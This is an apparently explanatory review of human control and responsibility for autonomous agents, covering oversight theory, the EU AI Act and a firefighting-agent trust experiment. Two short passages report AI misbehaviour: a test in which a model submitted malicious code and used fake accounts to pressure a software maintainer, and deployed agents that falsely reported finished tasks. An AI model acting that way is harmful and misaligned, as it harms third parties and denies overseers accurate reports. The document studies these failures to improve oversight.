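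Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. The first is to deny that all moral reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then the theories of responsibility no longer support the account. The third, which he finds most plausible, is to let tracing alone determine responsibility. Tracking would then specify only what the system should respond to, and the responsible people would be those who understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

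Under this proposal, the number of decisions an agent makes does not directly affect who is responsible. An agent could decide everything and still satisfy the tracing condition, as long as someone understands it well enough. Without that understanding, even an agent that decides very little could fail the condition. Autonomy still matters indirectly, because an agent that handles more kinds of situations is usually harder to understand.

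Baum and colleagues think that tracking can identify a responsible person after all. The head of the research group has to protect her students' time *because* she is their supervisor, so an agent that responds to this reason is responding to her reason. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply works only where one person's roles supply the reasons. Their account does not yet cover cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. Both are true of a fire brigade, with its officers, rules and suppliers.

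They also say that if the agent causes harm of a kind that the responsible person's role required her to guard against, she must answer for it, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. Answering means giving reasons, which is different from accepting blame. She may be able to show that the agenda was sound, or that she had an excuse for a gap in it. The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer, for instance because the agent ignored a sound agenda, but this does not reduce her own duty to answer.

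The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable for an action only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions beforehand also counts as responding to those reasons. Their reply seems a reasonable basis for demanding an explanation. But it doesn't identify anyone to punish, and they leave open who should pay compensation, so it won't satisfy people who worry about a gap in blame or liability.

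### Whether the values people give an agent govern what it does

This view assumes that an agent acts on the values people have given it. That is easy to check for the firefighting agents, which use short formulas, but much harder for large AI models, which learn their behaviour in training. A large model's answers about what is right may not reliably predict how it will act.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

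AISI deliberately runs these tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, as its August *Incident Report* explains. The rate of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often models would attack in ordinary use. But the gap between what a model says and what it does is a serious problem for prior control, because a model can answer questions about its values well and then act against those values. People have to test how it behaves in situations like those it will be used in.

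Reviewing an agent's conduct afterwards can fail too. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents, some of which reported that they had finished a task when they had not. A person who relied on such reports would revise the agenda based on false information. Baum and colleagues also warn that written agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. On their account, high autonomy is compatible with human control in principle, but current systems do not appear to meet the requirements. They think people should not deploy high-risk agents of this kind until those agents meet them.

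### What the view predicts

If the view is right, greater autonomy should not by itself reduce people's control. Control should depend more on how well people can instruct an agent, see what it did and correct it. When they change its instructions, its decisions should change to match. After several rounds of review, it should surprise them less often. They should trust an agent more when its decisions fit their values, no matter how many it makes.

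People who instructed an agent should also feel responsible for what it does, because it acts on their judgement. Van der Waa and colleagues doubt that they always will, because people may not notice what their revised instructions have changed, and a fast agent makes too many decisions for them to follow. The soldiers who rehearsed a mission with van Diggelen and colleagues said they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. A defender of the view can attribute this to poor feedback, and should then expect better reports to restore the sense of control even if the robot still decides as much as before.

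The 2025 firefighting experiment tests these predictions only indirectly, because its participants chose neither the agents' values nor the allocation thresholds. If this view is right, people who had no part in instructing the agents should have less control over the more autonomous one. The 2021 triage study is a more direct test because its participants stated their own values, but they did so only once and could not revise them after watching the agent work.

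## The view that a person placed in charge may have no real control

A fire brigade can lower its robot's autonomy by changing one setting, so that the robot asks an officer for approval before every decision. The setting alone gives the officer no extra time, information or options. Suppose the robot finds a victim, recommends driving on and waits ten seconds for an answer. The officer is watching three other robots and has never known this one to be wrong, and so approves. The officer formally made the decision, but the robot would have done the same without asking.

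Control depends on whether the person could have noticed a bad recommendation and changed what happened, and asking for their approval does not guarantee that they could do either. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that people can lose the ability to steer a system while remaining technically "in-the-loop", or legally liable for it. Lowering an agent's autonomy can also reduce control, because an agent that hands over more decisions leaves the person less time for each.

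### How operators absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and often the people who designed and managed it.

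One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident. Yet two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. A presidential commission also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

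In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own reading and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

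The operators in both cases made serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. She chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea, so they show that blame can be misplaced but not how often it is. She expects operators to absorb blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Those overdoses had come to light slowly, and investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

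### Whether the person controls the machine

*Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined case in which a drone carries a bomb towards a sports stadium. A defence system can bring the drone down, but the bomb will probably explode where it lands. An AI chooses a park as the crash site because it predicts few casualties there, and a human operator can confirm or veto the choice. The operator is in a hurry and doesn't check who is in the park. A kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die. People will probably blame the operator, who could hardly have second-guessed the AI. Christen and colleagues call people in this position "moral scapegoats".

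They suggest reversing the order. The AI would show the drone's path and the possible crash sites without recommending one, and the operator would choose. The AI would step in only if it detected signs of stress or a clear mistake. In their example, the operator sees the children and picks a site where more people are likely to die. The AI objects and recommends the park, and the operator makes the final decision knowing what is at stake.

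This comparison is not quite fair, because the second operator has time to look at the park. With the same time, the first might have noticed the children too. The order still matters, since a person who has to choose first cannot simply accept the AI's answer. But Christen and colleagues also consider letting the AI veto obvious human errors, and they leave open when a person may override the veto, so it is unclear who would be in control.

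### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
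- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone may lose this ability through lack of sleep, or because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

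Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Someone who lacks any of the three is therefore not responsible for failing to prevent a harm, whatever their job title, though they may be responsible for accepting a job they knew nobody could do properly.

The two officers below both work with a robot that only advises, so the robot's autonomy is equally low in each case.

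| Condition | Officer with time and real options | Officer who can only approve |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can send a crew, keep the robot beside the victim or send it on | Can reject the advice, but the robot then just waits |
| Epistemic access | Sees the pictures and temperature readings, and knows when the sensors tend to fail | Sees the words "rescue not advised" and a countdown |
| Self-control | Is rested and watches one robot | Is at the end of a long shift and watches four |
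| Fitting intentions | Wants the best outcome for the victim and the crew | Wants the same, but must justify every rejection in writing |

Sterz and colleagues expect that having to write a justification may make people pay more attention. But it may also lead people to accept a doubtful recommendation if they fear they could not defend overriding it.

Those who want people to make the morally sensitive decisions argue that it is fair to hold a person responsible only for what they understand and can influence. By that standard, it is unfair to hold the second officer responsible for the rescue. The brigade has avoided an obvious responsibility gap by putting the officer in charge of the decision, but the officer is no more responsible for it than if the robot had decided alone.

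The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for comparing two arrangements than for certifying that one is adequate.

### Automation bias and loss of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Sterz and colleagues note that it can be rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. Suppose a robot gives one bad recommendation in 200 and an officer needs a minute to check each. To find one mistake, the officer would spend more than three hours that could go to other work. If nothing goes wrong for some time, people may also slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". A more reliable agent may therefore get less scrutiny on the rare occasions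 when it fails.

People who are paying attention can be biased too. A judge who sees that a program has rated a defendant likely to reoffend tends to notice the facts that fit the rating. The judge may study the whole file and still reach a different conclusion than they would have without the program.

Baum and colleagues describe monitoring as the part of a supervisor's job that people find hardest to do well over time, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that they lose skills they no longer practise. Two of the three pilots on the Air France flight had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they mainly monitored.

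Even close attention may not give a person control if the machine is hard to predict. Christen and colleagues report an experiment in which participants watched the start of recorded moon landings in a computer game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right about 68% of the landings by a human expert and 58% of those by an AI, where guessing would give 50%. They also took longer to predict the AI's landings and did not realise that these predictions were less accurate. The experiment used only one game, but an overseer who cannot tell when an agent is about to fail has little basis for stepping in.

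The wider evidence on oversight is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite some studies in which people missed a system's errors, some in which they caught them, and some in which they overrode correct outputs. The risk of automation bias therefore depends on the system and the setting, and overriding a system more often is not always better.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management.

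Article 14 places the duty on the system's provider, who must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

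Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 14. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain biometric systems and systems for the administration of justice. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

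Machinery, which could well include a firefighting robot, is now handled separately under the EU's machinery rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Sterz and colleagues, writing shortly before the Act became law, called Article 14's list "a loose collection of items". The list includes both a concrete stop button and a vague requirement that people understand the system's limitations. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases, and it requires people to understand the system's output without mentioning its input. They also warned that the list gives too little guidance to the bodies writing the technical standards, so courts might later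 find that a system that meets the standards still lacks effective oversight.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing the requirement to make people aware of the bias. In the firefighting case, awareness may achieve little because an officer who knows about the bias still has only ten seconds. The manufacturer can warn officers about it but cannot decide how many robots a brigade gives each of them to watch.

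### The reply that such oversight is badly designed

People who favour human decisions can accept most of this and blame the design. The second officer in the table needs real alternatives, more time, fewer robots and better training. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers train with systems that make mistakes, which can help them recognise errors later. Overseers could also form their own view before seeing the machine's output. Making people think first seems to reduce the output's influence on their judgement, though they like the system less.

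*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight, applies similar thinking to the job as a whole. Designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but they can encourage good intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying.

Sometimes the remedy is to give people fewer decisions but a real choice in each. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this method led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely.

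The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks human oversight is hopeless, but Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training and similar measures have had inconsistent benefits. Some handovers may also be impossible to fix. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car programme abandoned a design in which the car drove itself and handed over only the hardest situations, because the programme could not reasonably make it work. Accepting the reply also means accepting the main point, since the officer's control comes from time, options and training, and a brigade can lower a robot's autonomy without providing any of them.

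### What the view predicts

If the view is right, lowering an agent's autonomy will not give people more influence over outcomes when they have little time or few real options, even if they report feeling more in control. Few will override the agent, even when it is wrong. Others will also blame them, or they will blame themselves, more than their influence justifies.

A low rate of overriding is weak evidence on its own that people lack control, because they should rarely override an agent that is usually right. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants overseeing a simulated drone rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. But nine of the ten situations included a safe action, so rejecting everything in them would have been a mistake. A better test would include enough bad recommendations to show whether people catch them. If hurried overseers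 who could only approve or reject still caught most of the errors, and their rejections prevented harm, that would be strong evidence against the view.

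## Do people trust and agree more with an agent that decides less?

In the 2025 firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, each participant worked with two agents that differed only in how many decisions they kept. Participants had slightly more moral trust in the agent that kept fewer decisions, and they agreed more with how it divided them. They did not clearly consider it more competent.

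Verhagen and colleagues predicted most of this from the argument that sensitive decisions should be left to people. However, part of the result follows from how they chose the two allocation thresholds. The experiment also cannot show whether participants minded the number of decisions an agent made or their seriousness.

### The participants and the task

Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Fifty-one were aged 25 to 34, and nobody reported an age above 44. Forty-four had a master's degree and 21 a bachelor's degree. They took part as laypeople, in person, in sessions of about an hour.

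Every participant completed one task with each agent, so the main comparison is between the same person's answers about the two agents. Verhagen and colleagues also divided the participants into three groups, which received different explanations. All three groups received messages from the agent describing the situation, the options, the predicted moral sensitivity and who would decide. One group received only these messages, another also saw a chart of the features' contributions, and the third saw the possible consequences of each option.

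The groups did not differ significantly in gender, age, education, gaming experience, willingness to take risks, trust in technology or sympathy for utilitarianism. Verhagen and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, the order of the agents and which agent was called Brutus and which Titus. None of these variations had a detectable effect on the results.

The simulation showed a burning building with 14 offices as a two-dimensional grid. The agent searched the offices, and the participant supervised it through buttons and a message window. Above the messages, the screen displayed the time left before the building collapsed, the temperature, the number of victims, the speed of the smoke, the location of the fire's source and a victim's distance from it. The countdown started at 150 simulated minutes, each lasting six seconds, so a task took at most 15 real minutes.

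Four kinds of decision came up:

- *Tactic*: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to putting out fires. This came up four times in each task, at intervals of 20 simulated minutes.
- *Extinguish or evacuate*: what to do first when the agent found mildly injured victims in a burning office. Firefighting guidelines generally favour extinguishing first, but evacuation may have to come first if the smoke is spreading fast and nobody knows where the fire started.
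- *Locating the source*: whether to send in firefighters to find where the fire started. This came up once, after 30 simulated minutes.
- *Rescue*: whether to send in firefighters for a critically injured victim whom the agent had found.

If participants chose to extinguish the fire first, iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit. If they chose to evacuate first, the fire sometimes spread. But firefighters always turned back when conditions were too dangerous, so a reckless order had less serious consequences for the participant than it would for a real officer. Most participants rescued every victim, and nobody rescued fewer than 82%.

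Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues registered eight predictions, one about autonomy and one about explanations for each of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Prediction about autonomy | Prediction about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Higher in the less autonomous agent | Lower in the more autonomous agent when it explains consequences |
| Moral trust | Higher in the less autonomous agent | In the more autonomous agent, highest with no extra information, then with the features, and lowest with consequences |
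| Agreement | Lower with the more autonomous agent when both explain consequences | Lower with the more autonomous agent when it explains consequences |
| Meaningful human control | Higher over the less autonomous agent | Higher over both agents when they explain consequences |

The researchers reasoned that people might trust the agent too much if they saw no extra information, because their picture of it would be incomplete, or if they saw a technical chart, because they might overestimate what it can do. They expected a list of consequences to make the moral stakes clearer.

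### How the agents estimate moral sensitivity

Verhagen and colleagues wanted the agents' formulas for moral sensitivity to be reasonable and easy to explain, and did not consider the modelling their main contribution.

The expert firefighters named four features for each decision, which Verhagen and colleagues used to write two versions of each situation for the survey. In one version of the rescue question, the fire has burned for 45 minutes, the victim is close to its source, the building can stand for another 30 minutes, and the air is hot enough to ignite materials inside. In the other, the fire has burned for 30 minutes, the victim is far from the source, and the temperature is lower.

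The 54 survey participants rated the moral sensitivity of each situation and described what would have to change for them to give a very different rating. They also rated how comfortable they would be if the robot made the decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable).

This produced 1,153 data points. Eight ratings from each of 54 people would give only 432, so most of the data presumably came from the answers about hypothetical changes. Verhagen and colleagues dropped the duration of the fire, which did not significantly predict the ratings, and arrived at four regression formulas for moral sensitivity, *M*, where *R* is the number of minutes before collapse:

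- *Tactic*: *M* = 0.37 + 0.002*R*, plus 3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, 4.63 if there is one or 4.65 if there are several, and plus 0.39 if the source of the fire is unknown.
- *Extinguish or evacuate*: *M* = 2.20 + 0.31 for each victim, minus 0.41 if the smoke is spreading at normal speed or 2.22 if it is spreading slowly, and plus 1.73 if the source is unknown.
- *Locating the source*: *M* = 3.58 − 0.020*R*, plus 2.27 if the number of victims is unclear, 3.76 if there is one or 3.26 if there are several, and minus 0.61 if the temperature is above the safety threshold or 1.48 if it is below.
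- *Rescue*: *M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R*, minus 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and minus 0.48 if the victim is close to the source.

In the formula for locating the source, moral sensitivity (*M*) is highest when the temperature is close to the safety threshold and lower when it is clearly above or below, so moral sensitivity is not the same as danger in these formulas. Perhaps people find a decision most sensitive when they can't easily tell whether the risk is acceptable. That might also explain why *M* is lower for a victim close to the fire's source, since the right answer may seem more obvious.

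The reliance on hypothetical answers is a weakness. Both versions of the rescue question gave the building 30 minutes, so the effect of time in that formula must come from people's answers about other cases. The difference between one victim and several in the formula for locating the source must also come from such answers, because the survey described the building as either empty or holding an unclear number of people. This may be why that formula gives a higher sensitivity to one victim than to several. Verhagen and colleagues report that the formulas are statistically significant, but not how closely they fit the ratings.

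Verhagen and colleagues got the figure of 4.2 by fitting a line to the comfort ratings and finding where it crossed from comfort to discomfort. The figure is about midway between the thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0. It is an average, so some people were presumably uncomfortable well below it and others comfortable well above it.

### When the two agents act differently

The agents act differently only when *M* is above 3.5 and no higher than 5.0. For a rescue with a high temperature and a victim far from the source, *M* passes 3.5 when about 59 minutes are left and 5.0 when about 29 are left.

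In the simulation, the temperature was close to the safety threshold until 50 minutes were left, when it rose above it. The rescue formula presumably treats "close" as below the threshold. With 25 minutes left, the temperature fell again if the team had put out more than 80% of the fires. The table shows the rescue decision at each stage for a victim far from the source.

| Minutes before collapse | Temperature | *M* | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
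|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Below threshold | 1.56 | Decides | Decides |
| 50 | Above threshold | 3.97 | Hands over | Decides |
| 40 | Above threshold | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 30 | Above threshold | 4.97 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | Above threshold | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |
| 20 | Below threshold again | 3.56 | Hands over | Decides |

The agents start to treat a victim like this differently when the temperature rises. If it stays high, they stop differing about 20 simulated minutes later, which is only about two minutes of real time. A participant whose agent found its critically injured victims before or after that period might have seen no difference in rescues.

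Whether the agents differed on the choice of tactic depended on the task. Participants knew the number of victims beforehand in one task but not in the other. When the number is known, *M* for this choice is always above 5.0 while anyone remains inside, so both agents hand it over. When the number is unknown, *M* stays between about 4.1 and 4.8, so only the less autonomous agent hands it over. The agents differ on locating the source when several victims are known to be inside, where *M* is 4.44 when the decision comes up. When the number is unclear, *M* is 3.45 and both agents keep the decision.

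The more autonomous agent rarely asked whether to extinguish or evacuate first. For example, if there are three mildly injured victims, the smoke is spreading fast and the source is unknown, *M* is 4.86 and the agent decides by itself. It would ask only if there were a fourth victim.

Each task seems to have involved about 13 decisions, based on a calculation from one of the published test statistics. The less autonomous agent handed over 70.62% of its decisions and the more autonomous one 18.58%, so a typical participant received about nine decisions from the first and two or three from the second. Participants could take decisions back from the agent and could also return decisions it had handed over.

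### Trust

Verhagen and colleagues measured trust after each task using eight words for capacity trust, including "reliable", "skilled" and "predictable", and eight for moral trust, including "ethical", "principled" and "candid".

The scores did not follow a normal distribution, so the researchers pooled the scores for both agents, ranked them from lowest to highest and tested whether one agent's scores tended to rank higher. With 144 scores, the average rank is 72.5. The *F* statistic compares the difference between the agents with the variation in the scores, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if autonomy had no effect.

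| Measure | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, mean out of 7 (standard deviation) | 5.81 (0.86) | 5.44 (1.22) | *F* = 9.32, *p* < 0.005, effect size 0.36 |
| Capacity trust, mean out of 7 (standard deviation) | 5.92 (0.87) | 5.65 (1.29) | *F* = 0.89, *p* = 0.34, effect size 0.11 |
| Agreement in the questionnaire, mean rank | 80.44 | 64.56 | *F* = 7.64, *p* < 0.01, effect size 0.33 |
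| Agreement in behaviour, mean rank | 87.26 | 57.70 | *F* = 28.63, *p* < 0.0001, effect size 0.63 |

The difference in moral trust is unlikely to be due to chance. Verhagen and colleagues predicted it in advance, and it would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five outcomes, which lowers the cutoff for *p* from 0.05 to 0.01. But the difference is small. Participants trusted the more autonomous agent less by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and they gave both agents high scores.

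The scores for the more autonomous agent also varied more. This could mean that most people trusted the two agents about equally while a minority trusted the more autonomous one much less. In that case, few people's scores would be close to the average.

Agents that gave the same kinds of messages should be equally candid, so people's ratings of them should differ mainly on words such as "ethical". Verhagen and colleagues average the ratings for all eight words, so it's unclear whether they did. Some participants may have rejected every word. Judging from the average ranks for moral trust, about five of the 144 scores seem to be missing, which would happen if someone answered "does not fit" to all eight.

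Verhagen and colleagues suggest that disagreement may have lowered moral trust, because participants could see the agent making decisions they thought it should have handed over. Every message gave the predicted moral sensitivity, so a participant could read that a decision scored 4.7 out of 6 and that the agent would still make it. If disagreement did lower moral trust, then trust and agreement are not separate evidence against the more autonomous agent.

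Autonomy had no detectable effect on capacity trust. This makes sense, because the agents were equally good at fighting fires and the proportion of victims rescued did not differ detectably between them. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that what an agent does affects capacity trust more than how much it decides. They note that earlier research, contrary to their own hypothesis, predicted that people would trust a more autonomous agent more to perform competently.

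Mean trust was lower for the more autonomous agent on both measures, by 0.37 points for moral trust and 0.27 for capacity trust. Only the difference in moral trust was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that autonomy leaves capacity trust unaffected, or that the two effects differ. Showing that they differ would take a direct comparison, which Verhagen and colleagues do not report. With 72 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a small effect on capacity trust.

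Contrary to the predictions, the explanations had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, but they did affect how often people took decisions back.

Both agents were also reliable. They followed the guidelines, and nearly all the victims survived. People may react differently to an agent that decides alone and gets somebody killed, which is when trust would matter most to a fire brigade. The difference between the agents might then be much larger, or it might disappear because people stopped trusting both.

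### Agreement

In a questionnaire by Verhagen and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed with most of the agent's allocations and whether they felt comfortable with most of them. The software also recorded the proportion of allocations each participant left unchanged. On both measures, people agreed more with the less autonomous agent. The researchers had predicted this only for agents that explained the consequences, but it held regardless of what the agents explained.

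Autonomy had its largest effect in the experiment on people's behaviour. Verhagen and colleagues report average ranks for agreement rather than average rates, so the result shows that people changed the more autonomous agent's allocations more consistently, but not how many more they changed.

This result is partly built into the design. The survey had shown that people become uncomfortable with an agent deciding when moral sensitivity passes 4.2. The less autonomous agent never makes a decision above that point itself, while the more autonomous agent makes every one between 4.2 and 5.0. Choosing a tactic when the number of victims is unknown falls in this range as long as at least 45 minutes are left. In effect, Verhagen and colleagues asked whether people were comfortable with the allocations of an agent built to make decisions people don't want it to make.

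The finding still has some value, because discomfort with a written description might not have led anyone to object in practice. The survey participants judged descriptions with no time pressure, while those in the experiment had a countdown, victims to find and an agent that would continue working if they did nothing.

The less autonomous agent also departs from what people said they wanted, but in the other direction. It hands over decisions with a moral sensitivity between 3.5 and 4.2, which the average survey participant was willing to leave to it. Participants could have found this tiresome and handed those decisions back to the agent. Their lower agreement with the more autonomous agent suggests that they minded being asked too rarely more than being asked too often. However, the thresholds are equally far from 4.2 only on the scale of moral sensitivity. If more of the decisions that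 came up fell between 4.2 and 5.0 than between 3.5 and 4.2, participants had more occasions to object to the more autonomous agent.

The measure of behaviour is also hard to interpret because changing an allocation means something different with each agent. The less autonomous agent handed over most decisions, so people would usually disagree with it by giving a decision back, whereas they would usually disagree with the more autonomous agent by taking one over. People may be reluctant to give a machine a moral decision that it has just described as sensitive, even if they would have let it decide without asking them. Their agreement with the less autonomous agent may therefore partly reflect a willingness to accept whatever they were given.

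High agreement is not always desirable. When an agent makes decisions that it should hand over to a person, a careful supervisor ought to disagree with it. Verhagen and colleagues consider the agreement rate relevant to control, because a person who overrides an agent is not passively accepting what it does.

### Which agent people preferred

After both tasks, Verhagen and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed a difference between Brutus and Titus, and which they would choose in real life. Only 52.78% had noticed the difference, although one agent had handed over nearly four times the share of decisions that the other had.

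The study's design may have made the difference between the agents harder to notice. When participants worked with the more autonomous agent in the task with a known number of victims, it handed them all four decisions about tactics. The less autonomous agent would have handed them the same four in the other task. The quiz questions during each task did not help participants tell the agents apart, because they tested a rule both agents followed, which was to hand over a decision when its predicted sensitivity was above the threshold. Participants were also busy searching for victims and may not have kept track of who made each decision.

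Of the 38 participants who noticed, 22 (57.89%) preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 (28.95%) preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 (13.16%) had no preference. A split of 22 to 11 could fairly easily be chance, since a simple sign test gives a *p* of about 0.08. The 22 are also less than a third of all 72 participants.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation that includes the experiment, suggests that people "prefer more involvement over greater agent autonomy". The stated preferences alone are too weak to support this claim. The results on agreement support it better, at least for the decisions on which the agents differed. The claim also fits *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults who often wanted AI agents to do much of the work while people kept some involvement, oversight or final authority.

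Because so many people failed to notice the difference, it is unclear why moral trust fell. If it fell only among those who noticed, they probably thought the agent decided too much. If it fell equally among the others, something less obvious must have affected them, such as a few decisions they disliked. Verhagen and colleagues do not compare the two groups' trust scores. For a fire brigade, the failure to notice may matter more than the preference, because officers cannot object to a robot's autonomy if they do not know how much it decides.

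### Whether people object to the number of decisions or their seriousness

When the threshold rises from 3.5 to 5.0, the agent makes more decisions, and the additional ones are more morally sensitive than any it made before. Either change could explain the lower agreement and moral trust.

Those who want people to make the sensitive decisions should expect the seriousness of an agent's decisions to matter more than their number, because they do not object to an agent that makes hundreds of routine decisions. Those who think an agent can decide alone under human control can also accept the result. They can point out that the more autonomous agent acted against the values recorded in the survey, since it made decisions that the average person did not want it to make. On their view, participants were right to trust it less, but a brigade that had chosen a threshold of 5.0 itself might have trusted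 it as much as the less autonomous agent.

A different experiment could separate the number of decisions an agent makes from their sensitivity. One agent would work in a building with many routine decisions and make nearly all of them, but hand over any with a sensitivity above 4.2. Another would make only a few decisions, including some very sensitive ones. If people trusted the first agent more, then sensitivity matters more than number. Letting participants choose the threshold before the task would also test whether they object to autonomy itself or only to autonomy they did not choose.

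The results also cover only part of the range of autonomy, since even the less autonomous agent made almost 30% of the decisions. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would not like having to make nearly all the decisions, so trust and agreement might be highest at a middle level of autonomy. Verhagen and colleagues also recommend a comparison with teams in which people allocate all the decisions themselves. Earlier research found that people preferred to let the agent allocate decisions, but they think this might change when the decisions are moral. Verhagen still lists the comparison as future work in the 2026 dissertation.

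It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real fire brigades. Verhagen and colleagues argue that participants were more engaged in person than they would have been online, and that the high stakes and time pressure they simulated occur well beyond firefighting. But the participants were young, highly educated laypeople who spent at most 15 minutes with each agent. Verhagen acknowledges in the dissertation that trust develops over repeated interactions, and that real teams will often include several people and several machines. An experienced officer who has had to answer for rescue decisions might object more strongly to a robot that makes them itself, but might come to prefer this after a year of good decisions by the robot.

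## Do people take back decisions the agent should not make?

Dynamic task allocation relies on the supervising officer to take back any decision the robot should have handed over. In the 2025 firefighting experiment, participants usually didn't take back the decisions that, by the researchers' standard, they should have.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues proposed classifying an operator's responses with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well people detect something from imperfect evidence, such as a disease from a medical test. Here, the operator has to detect when the robot has kept a morally sensitive decision that it should have left to the operator.

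The table shows two decisions that the more autonomous firefighting agent would keep. One is whether to send a crew in for a victim 40 minutes before the building collapses, with a predicted moral sensitivity of 4.47. The other is whether to switch to putting out fires in an empty building, with a predicted moral sensitivity of 0.57.

| Decision the robot keeps | The officer takes it back | The officer leaves it with the robot |
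|---|---|---|
| Whether to send a crew in for the victim | *Hit*: the officer weighs the victim's life against the crew's safety | *Miss*: the robot decides, and perhaps nobody considers the choice |
| Whether to put out fires in the empty building | *False alarm*: the officer spends time on a routine choice | *Correct rejection*: the officer can attend to something else |

The hit rate is the share of wrongly kept decisions that the operator takes back. The true discovery rate is the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary. Two of the five experts in the 2024 focus group thought the hit rate matters for meaningful human control but the true discovery rate does not, because an operator who steps in unnecessarily is still aware and in charge.

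This is plausible for a single intervention, but not as a general rule. An officer who took back every decision would have a perfect hit rate but little time to think about each one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI, warns that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion".

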